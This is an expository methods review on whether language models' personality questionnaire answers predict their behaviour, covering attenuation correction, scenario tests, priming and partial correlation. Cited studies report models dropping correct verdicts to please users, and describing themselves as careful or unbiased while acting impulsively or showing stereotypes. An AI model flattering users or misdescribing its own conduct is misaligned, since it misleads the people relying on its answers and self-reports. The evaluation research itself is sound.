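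For the behavioural measure, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that allowed the models to show the tendencies but didn't require it, and collected five responses to each request from every model. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the questionnaire's five factors. Each model's score was based on a median of 37 ratings.

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The table gives the result for each factor, along with the reliability of the human ratings and a corrected correlation.

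| Factor | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of the ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The correction is needed because noise in either measure weakens a correlation. If two groups of raters can't agree on which models are bold, no questionnaire can agree closely with both groups. Charles Spearman published the standard formula in 1904:

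corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of random error. For guardedness, the self-report's reliability is close to 1 and the ratings' reliability is 0.62, so the corrected value is −0.14/√0.62, or about −0.18. The denominator is also the highest correlation the two measures could be expected to show. In this study it was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, so the ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong relation if there had been one.

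Guardedness gives the clearest negative result. People distinguished between models more reliably on guardedness than on any other factor, but the models' self-reports didn't match people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, while people rated the model almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was nearly two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

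Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is 0.71, but the correction enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. The confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by √0.31 gives a range from about −0.3 to well above 1, the highest possible correlation. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It correlated more strongly with how often the model offered further help (0.35), so these items may measure how much a model adds unasked more than how long its responses are.

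The questionnaire's alphas are high, so random error in the self-reports can't explain their poor match with behaviour. Raising a reliability of 0.94 to a perfect 1 would increase the observed correlation by only about 3%. But high alphas don't show that the self-reports predict behaviour. A model that has learned to describe itself as a helpful assistant will agree with all the items that sound helpful, and those items will then correlate strongly with each other however it behaves.

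The correction also removes only random error. If raters consistently mistake a confident tone for boldness, they will agree with each other and their ratings will look reliable, but the correction won't remove the mistake. The 20 requests could also be at fault, since they may have given some tendencies little chance to appear.

Sixty of the 300 items described a scenario and asked the model to choose among four actions. Models that scored high on the ordinary rating items for a tendency were no more likely than others to score high on the scenario items for it (the average correlation was −0.07). Changing the format from ratings to choices reordered the models, and whether scenarios are the better measure is an open question.

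### Asking for choices instead of ratings

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2024) introduced a scenario test called TRAIT, based on the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these items into 1,600 narrower descriptions and wrote five situations for each, which made 8,000 multiple-choice questions. For example, the item "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds the walks less peaceful when they invite friends. Two of the four answers suit a sociable respondent, and the other two suit a solitary one. Two psychology professionals checked 200 items and identified the intended trait level 97.5% of the time.

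Scenarios reduced some of the practical problems with ratings. Eight models of the time, most of them small, refused 54% of the Big Five Inventory items when they could answer freely, compared with 3% of TRAIT's scenario-based Big Five questions. Reversing the answer options changed 62% of answers on the inventory and 34% on TRAIT. Rewording the questions changed about a quarter of the answers on both.

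The five situations for each description also show how much a choice depends on circumstances. For agreeableness and extraversion, the models' choices split three to two for just over half of the descriptions, compared with the 62.5% expected from coin tosses. For narcissism, the models made the same kind of choice in all five situations for 61% of descriptions. A narcissism score therefore predicts these models' choice in another situation fairly well, and much better than an extraversion score does.

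TRAIT treats the choices as the personality score and doesn't compare them with what the models do elsewhere. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings and choices directly. The researchers took questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned each into a claim about the advice the model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. From 155 such claims they generated 2,480 scenarios, each with one action that supports the claim and one that opposes it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted.

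The 25 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, rated the claims and answered the scenarios in their own words. For the scenarios, they were told to commit to one action, and another model then matched each answer to one of the two actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the self-reports only with answers to scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. If nearly everyone rejects an action, a model may reject it because it is plainly wrong, whatever the model's general tendency.

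All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one scenario, a user had five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told them to book it, while all the human respondents preferred to wait.

The mismatch in averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive choices. A model could advise thinking before acting in ordinary cases and still favour the quicker action in most of the finely balanced dilemmas in a test. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem. If the ratings are valid, models that choose impulsively more often should also rate themselves as more impulsive. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that the ratings often failed to predict this order.

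### The responses a model is likely to give

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. They did not ask models for ratings or explicit choices. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply was labelled with a trait if people who scored high on that trait tended to identify with the reply.

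Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each reply was for eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. A model's score for a trait c is the average log-probability of the replies with that label, taken first within each request and then over all n requests that have one:

score(c) = (1/n) × Σ over requests s of [average of log P(reply | s)].

A model that assigns higher probability to agreeable replies than to open-minded ones scores higher on agreeableness than on openness. The researchers used these scores to rank the traits within each model, then compared that ranking with the one from a questionnaire. They did the same for ten values, such as benevolence and power.

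Two questionnaires for the same traits or values ranked them similarly, with average correlations of 0.77 for the Big Five and 0.74 for the values. The rankings from the longer questionnaires correlated only 0.26 and 0.31 with those from the reply probabilities. The Big Five results for single models are very noisy because there are only five traits to rank, and they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The difference between the two kinds of agreement was still statistically significant across the eight models, and it remained so when the researchers accounted for longer replies being less probable.

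The researchers suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item is asking about. Seven of the models could usually tell which trait a Big Five item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.83 out of 1, but they scored only 0.09 on the advice replies. The researchers then made the items less obvious, for example by changing "Is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation in ratings explained by the trait an item belongs to fell from 49% to 24%, compared with about 9% for random labels. On average, the ratings agreed more closely with the reply probabilities. Some of the consistency in ordinary questionnaires therefore comes from their obvious wording, and making the wording less obvious seems to make the scores slightly better predictors.

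Song and colleagues also gave models demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or someone left-wing, and checked whether scores shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups in a European survey. The questionnaire scores did so in 62 of 80 cases, while the scores from reply probabilities did so in 40, the number expected by chance. As with Han and colleagues' agreeable persona, a test that used only the questionnaire would have overestimated what the prompt achieved.

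The method has its own limit, because the prepared reply to which a model assigns the highest probability may not be what the model would write itself. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten that a model had just produced, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth of the fifteen. The prepared replies were therefore plausible for these models, but the models might still usually write something else.

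### Is prediction any better in people?

Mischel found correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30 between people's questionnaire scores and their behaviour. Failing to predict one card game doesn't make a model's self-report worthless, since a person's would do little better. The average correlation across 25 models is lower, at 0.09, but its confidence interval reaches 0.18, just below Mischel's range.

However, this defence applies mainly to single acts, and several of these studies combined many acts. Contreras combined responses to 20 requests, and Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over many scenarios for each trait. Epstein's work on people suggests that pooling should make behaviour much easier to predict. The 0.38 that Serapio-García and colleagues cite for people also comes from comparing questionnaires with a body of text, so it is a fairer benchmark for Contreras's result than a figure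 based on single acts.

A lack of variety among the models could also weaken the correlations, since similar respondents are hard to rank. This may matter for the Big Five, on which most models have similar profiles. It doesn't explain the result for guardedness, because the self-reports and the human ratings each distinguished the models reliably but ranked them differently.

The results from Han and colleagues are even harder to explain by the weak link between traits and behaviour seen in people, because they concern the direction of the effect as well as its strength. If a trait truly correlated 0.20 with a behaviour in the expected direction, and a tester had 27 runs of a model, about 17% of such tests would be statistically significant, and about 99% of the significant results would be in the expected direction. Han and colleagues found that 24% of tests were significant, which is fairly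 close to 17%, but only 52% of the significant results were in the expected direction. Some of the expectations taken from research on people may be wrong, so the share could reasonably be lower than 99%, but even a weak version of the human pattern would have produced much more than 52%.

Song and colleagues checked the objection on people. They split the human raters into five groups, used four to work out which replies go with which traits, and tested the result on the fifth. People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so the advice scenarios are related to what the questionnaires measure, at least in people. The test doesn't show that the relation is strong, so we can't use it to judge how far the models fall short.

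The objection is most convincing for a single new situation, where trait scores predict little about either a person or a model. But a model may still behave quite regularly in that situation. When Taubenfeld and colleagues gave a model the same dilemma 20 times, it recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average, even where people were evenly divided. The details of each dilemma decided the advice, and an impulsiveness score averages over those details. Someone who wants to know what a model will say about a flash sale would probably learn more by asking it about several flash sales than by giving it an impulsiveness questionnaire.

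## Questionnaires about one specific behaviour, and the effect of a shared conversation

Asking about flash sales instead of impulsiveness follows old advice from social psychology to predict a particular act by asking about that act. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), a handbook chapter on this research, reports that general attitudes correlate well with broad patterns of behaviour but predict specific acts poorly.

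Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed how much the wording of a question matters in a 1979 study of contraceptive pill use. Women's use of the pill over two years correlated only 0.08 with their attitudes to birth control in general. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it in the next two years.

### The theory of planned behaviour

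Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour (1991) treats the intention to do something as the most direct predictor of doing it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others (the subjective norm) and how far they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). Perceived control also helps to predict the act itself. Armitage and Conner explain in a 2001 meta-analysis that practical barriers can stop people from acting on even a strong intention. Someone who firmly intends to swim on Monday may find the pool closed. Armitage and Conner found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour, well above the 0.20 to 0.30 that Mischel reported for traits.

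*TPB Questionnaire Construction*, a guide to writing such questionnaires, tells researchers to begin by defining the target, action, context and time of the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such items for a card game. One asks whether the respondent intends to follow "a loss-averse strategy" in this game "over the next 20 rounds". It specifies the action, context and time, and the target (the cards) is clear from the game. They also used traits to predict the same behaviour, including neuroticism, which has items such as "worries a lot". A respondent could worry about exams or family and still turn over cards freely.

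In latent state-trait terms, a trait item is only about the respondent's general level. An item about the next 20 rounds can also capture effects specific to the occasion, so the share of variance in behaviour that is due to the trait doesn't limit how well the item can predict that behaviour.

### Specific items for language models

Han and colleagues found almost no link between Big Five scores and behaviour. In a study published in June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether this was because the traits were too broad. They gave eleven models both broad trait questionnaires and questionnaires about specific behaviours. The models, all released by the end of 2025, included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks were similar to Han and colleagues', but each came with items about two policies a respondent might follow.

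| Task | Policies in the items | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Calibrated confidence; keeping confidence stable | How well confidence matches accuracy on 30 factual questions, and how much it changes on review |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgement; deferring to the user when uncertain | Share of 52 moral verdicts that the model drops when the user gives the opposite one |
| Risk-taking | Loss-averse; gain-seeking | Average number of cards turned over in 20 rounds |
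| Implicit bias | Unbiased categorisation; fast, intuitive categorisation | How strongly the model pairs social groups with stereotyped words in six tests |

A model rated 13 items about one policy on a scale from 1 to 7 and then did the task. The researchers did not tell it to act as it had said it would. They scored how closely its behaviour followed the policy and correlated these scores with its ratings.

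They ran the experiment with the questionnaire and task in the same session, and again in separate sessions. The parameter runs used 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, much as in Han and colleagues' study, which made 54 runs for each model and task across both session arrangements. In the persona runs, the model played 30 characters, which made 60 runs.

The table gives the average within-model correlations for the parameter runs. The last two columns show how well the same-session and separate-session versions of each measure agreed.

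| Task | Link in the same session | Link in separate sessions | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same session, the best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Three of the 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, fewer than chance would typically produce, and two of these were in the wrong direction.

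### Why the link with sycophancy disappeared

A model's self-reports and behaviour can correlate because something inside the model causes both. For example, a model that training has made deferential may both describe itself as deferential and give way to users. This correlation should remain when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. The correlation can also come from priming, in which the questionnaire and the model's answers stay in the conversation and influence what the model does next. Moving the task to a new conversation removes that influence.

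The model completed the questionnaire first in both versions, so it rated itself under the same conditions. The versions differed only during the task, when the model could still see the questionnaire if it was in the same session. On sycophancy, self-reports agreed fairly well between the two versions, but behaviour didn't agree at all. The models dropped 0% of their verdicts on average after the items about independent judgement, compared with 43% after the items about deferring and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation.

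The average stability of −0.02 also does not show that some models reversed their behaviour. For Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the correlation between sycophantic behaviour in the two versions was about −0.9 or lower. These models gave in to the user most of the time in a fresh conversation but hardly ever right after the questionnaire.

This is strong evidence of priming on the sycophancy task. The results for risk-taking are less clear. The fall from 0.22 to 0.12 was not statistically significant, and self-reports of risk-taking had a stability of only 0.23, although Kocielnik and colleagues describe self-reports as highly consistent on all four tasks.

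Even the Big Five questionnaire changed behaviour, though it mentions neither card games nor disagreeing with users. With it in the conversation, the models abandoned 17% of their verdicts instead of 55%, and turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. Their implicit bias barely changed. Martorell and Bianchi found that a question can shift a model's internal activations, and here the questions also changed the models' later behaviour. A tester who gives a questionnaire and then measures sycophancy in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often the model gives in to users in ordinary use. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate sessions for safety tests.

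People also change their behaviour after answering questions about it, but usually much less. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A later review of health behaviour, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of only 0.06 for questionnaires. *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior* reported a randomised trial with overweight adults, in which participants who completed a planned-behaviour questionnaire later reported slightly more exercise. The effect was 0.20, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was zero.

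### The influence of a single answer

The same-session experiment can't show whether the models responded to their own ratings or only to the items' wording. A prompt that mentions independent judgement 13 times may encourage it, whatever ratings the model gives. To separate the two, a tester would have to keep the items the same and change the model's ratings, which Kocielnik and colleagues didn't do.

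Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used this kind of control with simple yes/no questions. The study asked 22 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess a game?". It inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and measured the effect on the second:

coupling = L(second answer | first answer Yes) − L(second answer | first answer No).

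L is the log-odds of "Yes", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "No". A positive coupling means the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. The two conversations differ only in the one inserted word, so the wording of the questions can't explain the effect.

Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in most of the models. Armstrong also found a direction in each model's activations that carries this effect. Removing it across a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction generally left most of it. This is direct evidence that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, though Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models write them.

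The influence can also make answers less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the question pairs had a positive coupling, so a "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" less likely. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the share was 12% when the system prompt described a survey respondent and 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Priming can therefore create a positive or negative link between self-report and behaviour, and the system prompt can determine which.

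### Two policies, two clusters

Kocielnik and colleagues calculate each correlation in their parameter runs from 27 runs about one policy and 27 about the other. A correlation can be high simply because the model endorses and follows one policy more than the other. Scatter plots in the paper's appendix show this for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, where the runs form two separate clusters. Risk-taking is the only behaviour that also rises gradually with the ratings among runs about the same policy.

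Suppose that ratings and behaviour are completely unrelated among runs about the same policy. With equal numbers of runs for each policy and equal spread within them, the correlation over all the runs is

r = d₁d₂ / √[(4 + d₁²)(4 + d₂²)],

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two policies in ratings and in behaviour, in standard deviations within a policy. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 7, r is 7/√(5 × 53), or about 0.43. The average differences that Kocielnik and colleagues report for sycophancy are of this size, 0.92 for attitude ratings and 7.50 for behaviour. The comparison is rough, because these averages ignore the direction of each difference. But it suggests that the wording of the policies could account for most of the 0.47, even if a model's exact rating had no bearing on what it did.

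The researchers tried to control for differences in how models use the rating scale. For each setting, they subtracted the ratings for one policy from those for the other, did the same with behaviour, and correlated the two differences. The correlation was 0.46 for risk-taking and −0.02 for sycophancy. They also report −0.37 for honesty but advise against interpreting it, because calibrated confidence and stable confidence aren't opposites.

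The check is also hard to interpret for the other tasks, because it uses raw behaviour, such as the number of cards turned over, instead of how closely the model followed each policy. A model that strongly endorses both policies and follows both will turn over few cards after one questionnaire and many after the other. Its behaviour then differs greatly while its ratings stay the same, even though it did what it said both times. Correlating ratings with policy-following separately for each policy would be a simpler way to remove the shared influence of the wording.

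### A negative correlation that counts as a success

Kocielnik and colleagues expected a negative link for implicit bias. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and the researchers suggest the models do something similar. They count the −0.59 as fitting the theory.

The two clusters could explain this more simply. Suppose a model rates its intention to categorise without bias at 6 and its intention to categorise intuitively at 4, but shows the same strong stereotypes in every run. Its behaviour might score 0.1 for following the unbiased policy and 0.9 for following the intuitive one. The correlation between the ratings and the behaviour scores is then −1, even though the model's bias never increases with its intention. The reported figures are close to this case, since switching the policy moved the models' ratings by 2.98 standard deviations and their bias by only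 0.73.

The stability of 0.98 has a similar explanation. A bias that hardly changes will produce nearly the same two scores in every session. The negative correlation is still good evidence that many of these models give answers describing an unbiased approach they don't follow, but it is poor evidence that trying to avoid bias makes it worse.

In the separate sessions, the task didn't mention a policy, and the researchers apparently scored the same behaviour against both policies. A positive link therefore means that a model endorses the policy closer to what it does anyway. For honesty, this result is the best candidate for evidence of a common cause inside the models. But no single measure covers both honesty policies, so some of the 0.53 may come from comparing two different scores. Kocielnik and colleagues call the finding provisional. The two sessions also shared a system prompt, which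 could have influenced both measures.

### Which items, and which models

The main correlation reported for sycophancy, 0.47, comes from the intention items. The researchers had picked the subjective norm as the part of the theory most relevant to sycophancy, since giving way to a user is a response to social pressure, but those items correlated only 0.19 with behaviour in the same session. Using intention is defensible, because in Ajzen's theory it is the closest predictor of any act. However, the paper is inconsistent about which part should matter for the other tasks. A table assigns risk-taking to perceived control and honesty to attitude, while the task descriptions do the reverse. The choice matters for risk-taking, where the correlation was 0.22 for intention, 0.14 for perceived control and 0.02 for attitude.

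The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven. Models filled in the Big Five questionnaire once per setting, and it contains no policies, so two clusters could not raise its correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but regard naming the behaviour as the advantage they wanted to test.

They also argue that unreliable scores don't explain the failure of the Big Five, because its alphas were as high as people's. But those alphas come from the persona runs, and the failure comes from the parameter runs. In the parameter runs, a model's trait scores barely correlated with its scores at the same setting in another session (0.01 to 0.10), so they varied almost entirely by chance and couldn't predict much. The persona runs are a fairer test, at least for openness, which had a stability of 0.61. The strongest of the eight correlations reported for the Big Five in those runs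 was 0.21, between openness and risk-taking in the same session. The others were between −0.08 and 0.09.

Results also differed enormously from model to model. In the same session, the link for honesty was 0.97 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company. The way the researchers averaged these correlations favours the extreme ones. They converted each correlation to

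z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

averaged the results and converted back. This is a standard method, but a correlation of 0.97 becomes 2.09 while one of 0.15 stays at 0.15. In separate sessions, three models had honesty correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, and seven were at 0.15 or below. A plain average is about 0.34 instead of 0.53. For sycophancy in the same session, it is 0.33 instead of 0.47.

Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate sessions, at 0.65 and 0.66. For Qwen3 235B, the link fell from 0.72 in the same session to −0.14 in separate sessions. A tester who found a strong link in the same session could not have known whether it would persist in separate ones.

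Kocielnik and colleagues describe the same-session links as reaching the human level because they averaged 0.40 when implicit bias was excluded. But the human figure of 0.47 comes from comparing different people, while theirs comes from comparing runs of one model. There is little evidence that the questionnaires help in choosing between models. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as expected from people, with a standardised slope of 0.63. But the only other significant result among eight combinations of trait and task was that models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, contrary to expectation.

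### Do personas restore the link?

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 short character descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, because a character might give the model a particular identity to express, which changing the temperature or random seed does not. The characters made self-reports steadier between sessions. The correlation for intention rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for openness from 0.01 to 0.61.

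Personas did not restore the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour in separate sessions. For sycophancy it rose from −0.07 to 0.09, still not clearly above zero, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Risk-taking and implicit bias hardly changed. The two models that had a positive link in the parameter runs kept a weaker one with personas, and no other model gained one.

These characters may have been unlikely to help, because being a discus thrower is unrelated to whether someone defers to a user. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, assigned the relevant traits directly. They built eleven tasks, each aimed at one narrow part of a Big Five trait, and kept only tasks in which people's choices correlated with their self-reports. The model chose a number from 0 to 99 and explained its choice, and GPT-5.4 converted the response into a trait score from 1 to 5.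 The prompts assigned each trait at a high level (target score 4) or a low level (target score 2).

For 12 of the 14 models, behaviour was further from the target than self-reports were. The average distance was about 0.59 points for behaviour and 0.44 for self-reports. A model that stayed at the midpoint of 3 would have been 1 point away, so these personas probably changed behaviour too, but less than they changed self-reports. Some of the apparent change in behaviour could come from the written explanations, where a model can sound like its character whatever number it chooses.

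Yang and colleagues then had models state their traits before acting, work out which ones the situation involved, and plan a response to match. This reduced the mismatch in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding a model of its persona produced about four fifths of the full procedure's improvement. Both methods put a description of the character into the conversation just before the decision, so the better match could be due to priming. The improvement doesn't show that a questionnaire given in another conversation would predict the same choices.

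## How partial correlation controls for a third variable

A questionnaire score and a behaviour can correlate because both depend on something else. In the persona experiments, both depended on a description in the prompt. Across models, both could depend on how hard each company trained its model to please people. A model trained hard to please may rate itself as very agreeable and also write warm replies. Agreeableness ratings would then correlate with warmth across all models, even if the two were unrelated among models trained equally hard to please. Partial correlation estimates the correlation that remains after subtracting from each measure the part that a third variable predicts linearly.

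### The formula and a worked example

If X is the trait score, Y the behaviour score and Z the third variable, the partial correlation is

r(XY.Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)].

The product r(XZ) r(YZ) is the correlation X and Y would have if Z were the only thing connecting them. The numerator subtracts this product from the observed correlation. The denominator rescales the result, because X and Y both vary less once the part that Z predicts is removed.

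Suppose that agreeableness ratings correlate 0.50 with the warmth of models' replies, and that a measure of social desirability correlates 0.60 with the ratings and 0.70 with warmth. Social desirability alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, which leaves 0.08 of the original 0.50. Dividing by √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.57, gives a partial correlation of 0.14. The ratings therefore account for 25% of the variation in warmth, but only 2% of the variation in warmth that social desirability doesn't predict.

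Regression gives the same answer. The tester predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors (the residuals). With standardised scores, a model one standard deviation above average on social desirability has a predicted rating of 0.60 and a predicted warmth of 0.70. If its actual scores are 1.00 and 0.50, its residuals are 0.40 and −0.20, so it rates itself higher and behaves less warmly than its social desirability score predicts. Across all models, the residuals correlate at 0.14.

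A physics test shows why this can be useful. Yang, Wells and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses*, analysed the answers of more than 4,500 students. Two questions on a test can correlate simply because strong students get most questions right. Once the researchers controlled for the total score, the correct answers separated into small groups that required similar reasoning. (Their explanation of the residuals has the regression backwards, predicting Z from X and Y, but their formula is the standard one.)

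Partial correlation controls for a third variable, Z, by arithmetic, without anyone holding Z fixed. Subtracting the part of each score that Z predicts makes sense if Z affects both scores and the tester has measured Z well.

### Several controls, categories and ranks

To control for several variables, the tester predicts X and Y from all of them together and correlates the residuals. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the same result. Suppose that general capability correlates 0.30 with the agreeableness ratings, 0.40 with warmth and not at all with social desirability. Removing social desirability first turns the 0.30 into 0.375 and the 0.40 into 0.56. The second step is then

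(0.14 − 0.375 × 0.56) / √[(1 − 0.375²)(1 − 0.56²)] ≈ −0.09.

An apparent correlation of 0.50 has become slightly negative after two controls.

Each control also removes one degree of freedom from the significance test, leaving n − 2 − k for n models and k controls. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level with no controls, 0.42 with three and 0.51 with ten.

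Categories can serve as controls if the tester codes them as indicator variables, which are 1 for cases in the category and 0 for the rest. For example, in the two-policy sycophancy experiment, Z could be the policy named in the questionnaire. Controlling for it would leave only the correlation among runs about the same policy.

Subtracting category averages works poorly when most categories have only one member. The 25 models that Contreras tested come from 17 developers, 13 of which contributed a single model. Removing each developer's average would give those 13 models residuals of zero, so the result would depend on 12 models from four developers. Contreras instead recalculated the correlations 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. This shows whether a result depends on one developer, but it doesn't remove what models from the same developer have in common.

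For ranks, the tester puts Spearman correlations into the same formula, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The tester can also compute residuals first and then rank them, which can give a different answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used residuals in a study of how cleanly a model's activations separate two kinds of answer and how strongly steering then changes its choices. Over six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between these two measures was 0.76. After they controlled for the dataset with indicator variables, the Pearson correlation was 0.74 and the Spearman correlation 0.56. A difference that large suggests that extreme cases or a nonlinear relation account for some of the Pearson figure.

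### Which third variables to measure

At least seven third variables could connect a language model's questionnaire score to its behaviour, or to its score on another questionnaire.

| Third variable | How it could create a correlation | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias | The model favours one end of the scale, or one answer label, in both tests | Average the raw forward and reverse means on an unrelated questionnaire and subtract the midpoint |
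| Social desirability | The model describes itself well and also behaves well when a test is obvious | Compare ratings of single items with ratings of the same items in a batch |
| General capability | Stronger models may both rate themselves differently and do better on the task | Benchmark scores, or the logarithm of parameter count |
| Answer length and formatting | Raters may take a long or neatly laid-out reply for a helpful one | Count words, headings, lists and exclamation marks |
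| Persona or system prompt | The model follows the same instruction in both tests | Record which prompt each run used, or the trait level it assigned |
| Developer family | Models from one company share training data and methods | Code the developer, or leave out one developer at a time |
| Overlapping wording | The same statement counts towards both scores | Count the shared items |

Improving the questionnaires deals with response bias and overlapping wording better than statistical control does. Balanced keying cancels most response bias before anyone computes a correlation, and a tester can delete a shared item from one of the scales. If two scales of 20 otherwise unrelated items share two items, and the model answers those the same way both times, the scales will correlate at 0.10. Plisiecki and colleagues left out one questionnaire because it shared 33 of its 36 items with another.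 By the same arithmetic, those two would correlate at about 0.92 even if the items were unrelated to each other.

Social desirability is harder to measure. Okada and colleagues collected desirability ratings for 100 statements and averaged 60 ratings for each. A tester could check how closely a model's self-ratings match these averages. But the self-ratings of a model that really is organised and friendly would also match them closely, so controlling for the match would remove part of the trait being measured.

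Questionnaires for people get round this with statements that hardly anyone could truthfully agree with, such as "I have never told a lie." Language models may interpret such statements differently. Plisiecki and colleagues included a standard questionnaire of this type, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Their score from it had a correlation of 0.91, in absolute value, with the component that partly reflects claims to human experiences, though the official scoring key might give a lower figure. Controlling for their score would remove much more than the wish to look good.

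Controlling for model size is a poor substitute for controlling for response bias. The two were only weakly related in the open models that Meyer and colleagues tested, so controlling for size would remove at most about 6% of the variation in how strong the bias is. A partial correlation that controls for size also assumes that trait and behaviour are related in the same way at every size. Han and colleagues found that the relationship between agreeableness and sycophancy reversed between large and small models, which a single partial correlation across all the models they tested would have hidden.

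### Do long or enthusiastic replies explain the agreement?

Contreras used partial correlation to follow up an odd result for responsiveness, the factor about adapting to users and engaging with them. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated whether each of the 2,500 replies addressed the user's specific situation, using the same statement as the human raters. None rated a model from its own developer.

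Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, although judges and humans agreed fairly well. One possible reason is that models that rate themselves as responsive write long, heavily formatted or enthusiastic replies, and the judges rate such replies higher than people do. Contreras therefore controlled for each model's average reply length, use of markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) and rate of exclamation marks.

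| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report and LLM judges | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Self-report and humans | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| LLM judges and humans | 0.59 | 0.58 |

If the three features explained the agreement between self-report and judges, the correlation should have fallen towards zero. Instead it rose.

Controlling for Z can raise a correlation for two reasons. If Z is positively related to one measure and negatively related to the other, the product of those two correlations in the numerator is negative, and subtracting it adds to the correlation. Z can also account for variation in one measure that is irrelevant to the other. Removing that variation shrinks the denominator and makes the remaining scores match more closely. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

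The exclamation marks have both effects. Across the 25 models, their rate correlates −0.41 with self-reported responsiveness and 0.05 with the judges' ratings. Controlling for them alone gives

[0.53 − (−0.41)(0.05)] / √[(1 − 0.41²)(1 − 0.05²)] ≈ 0.60.

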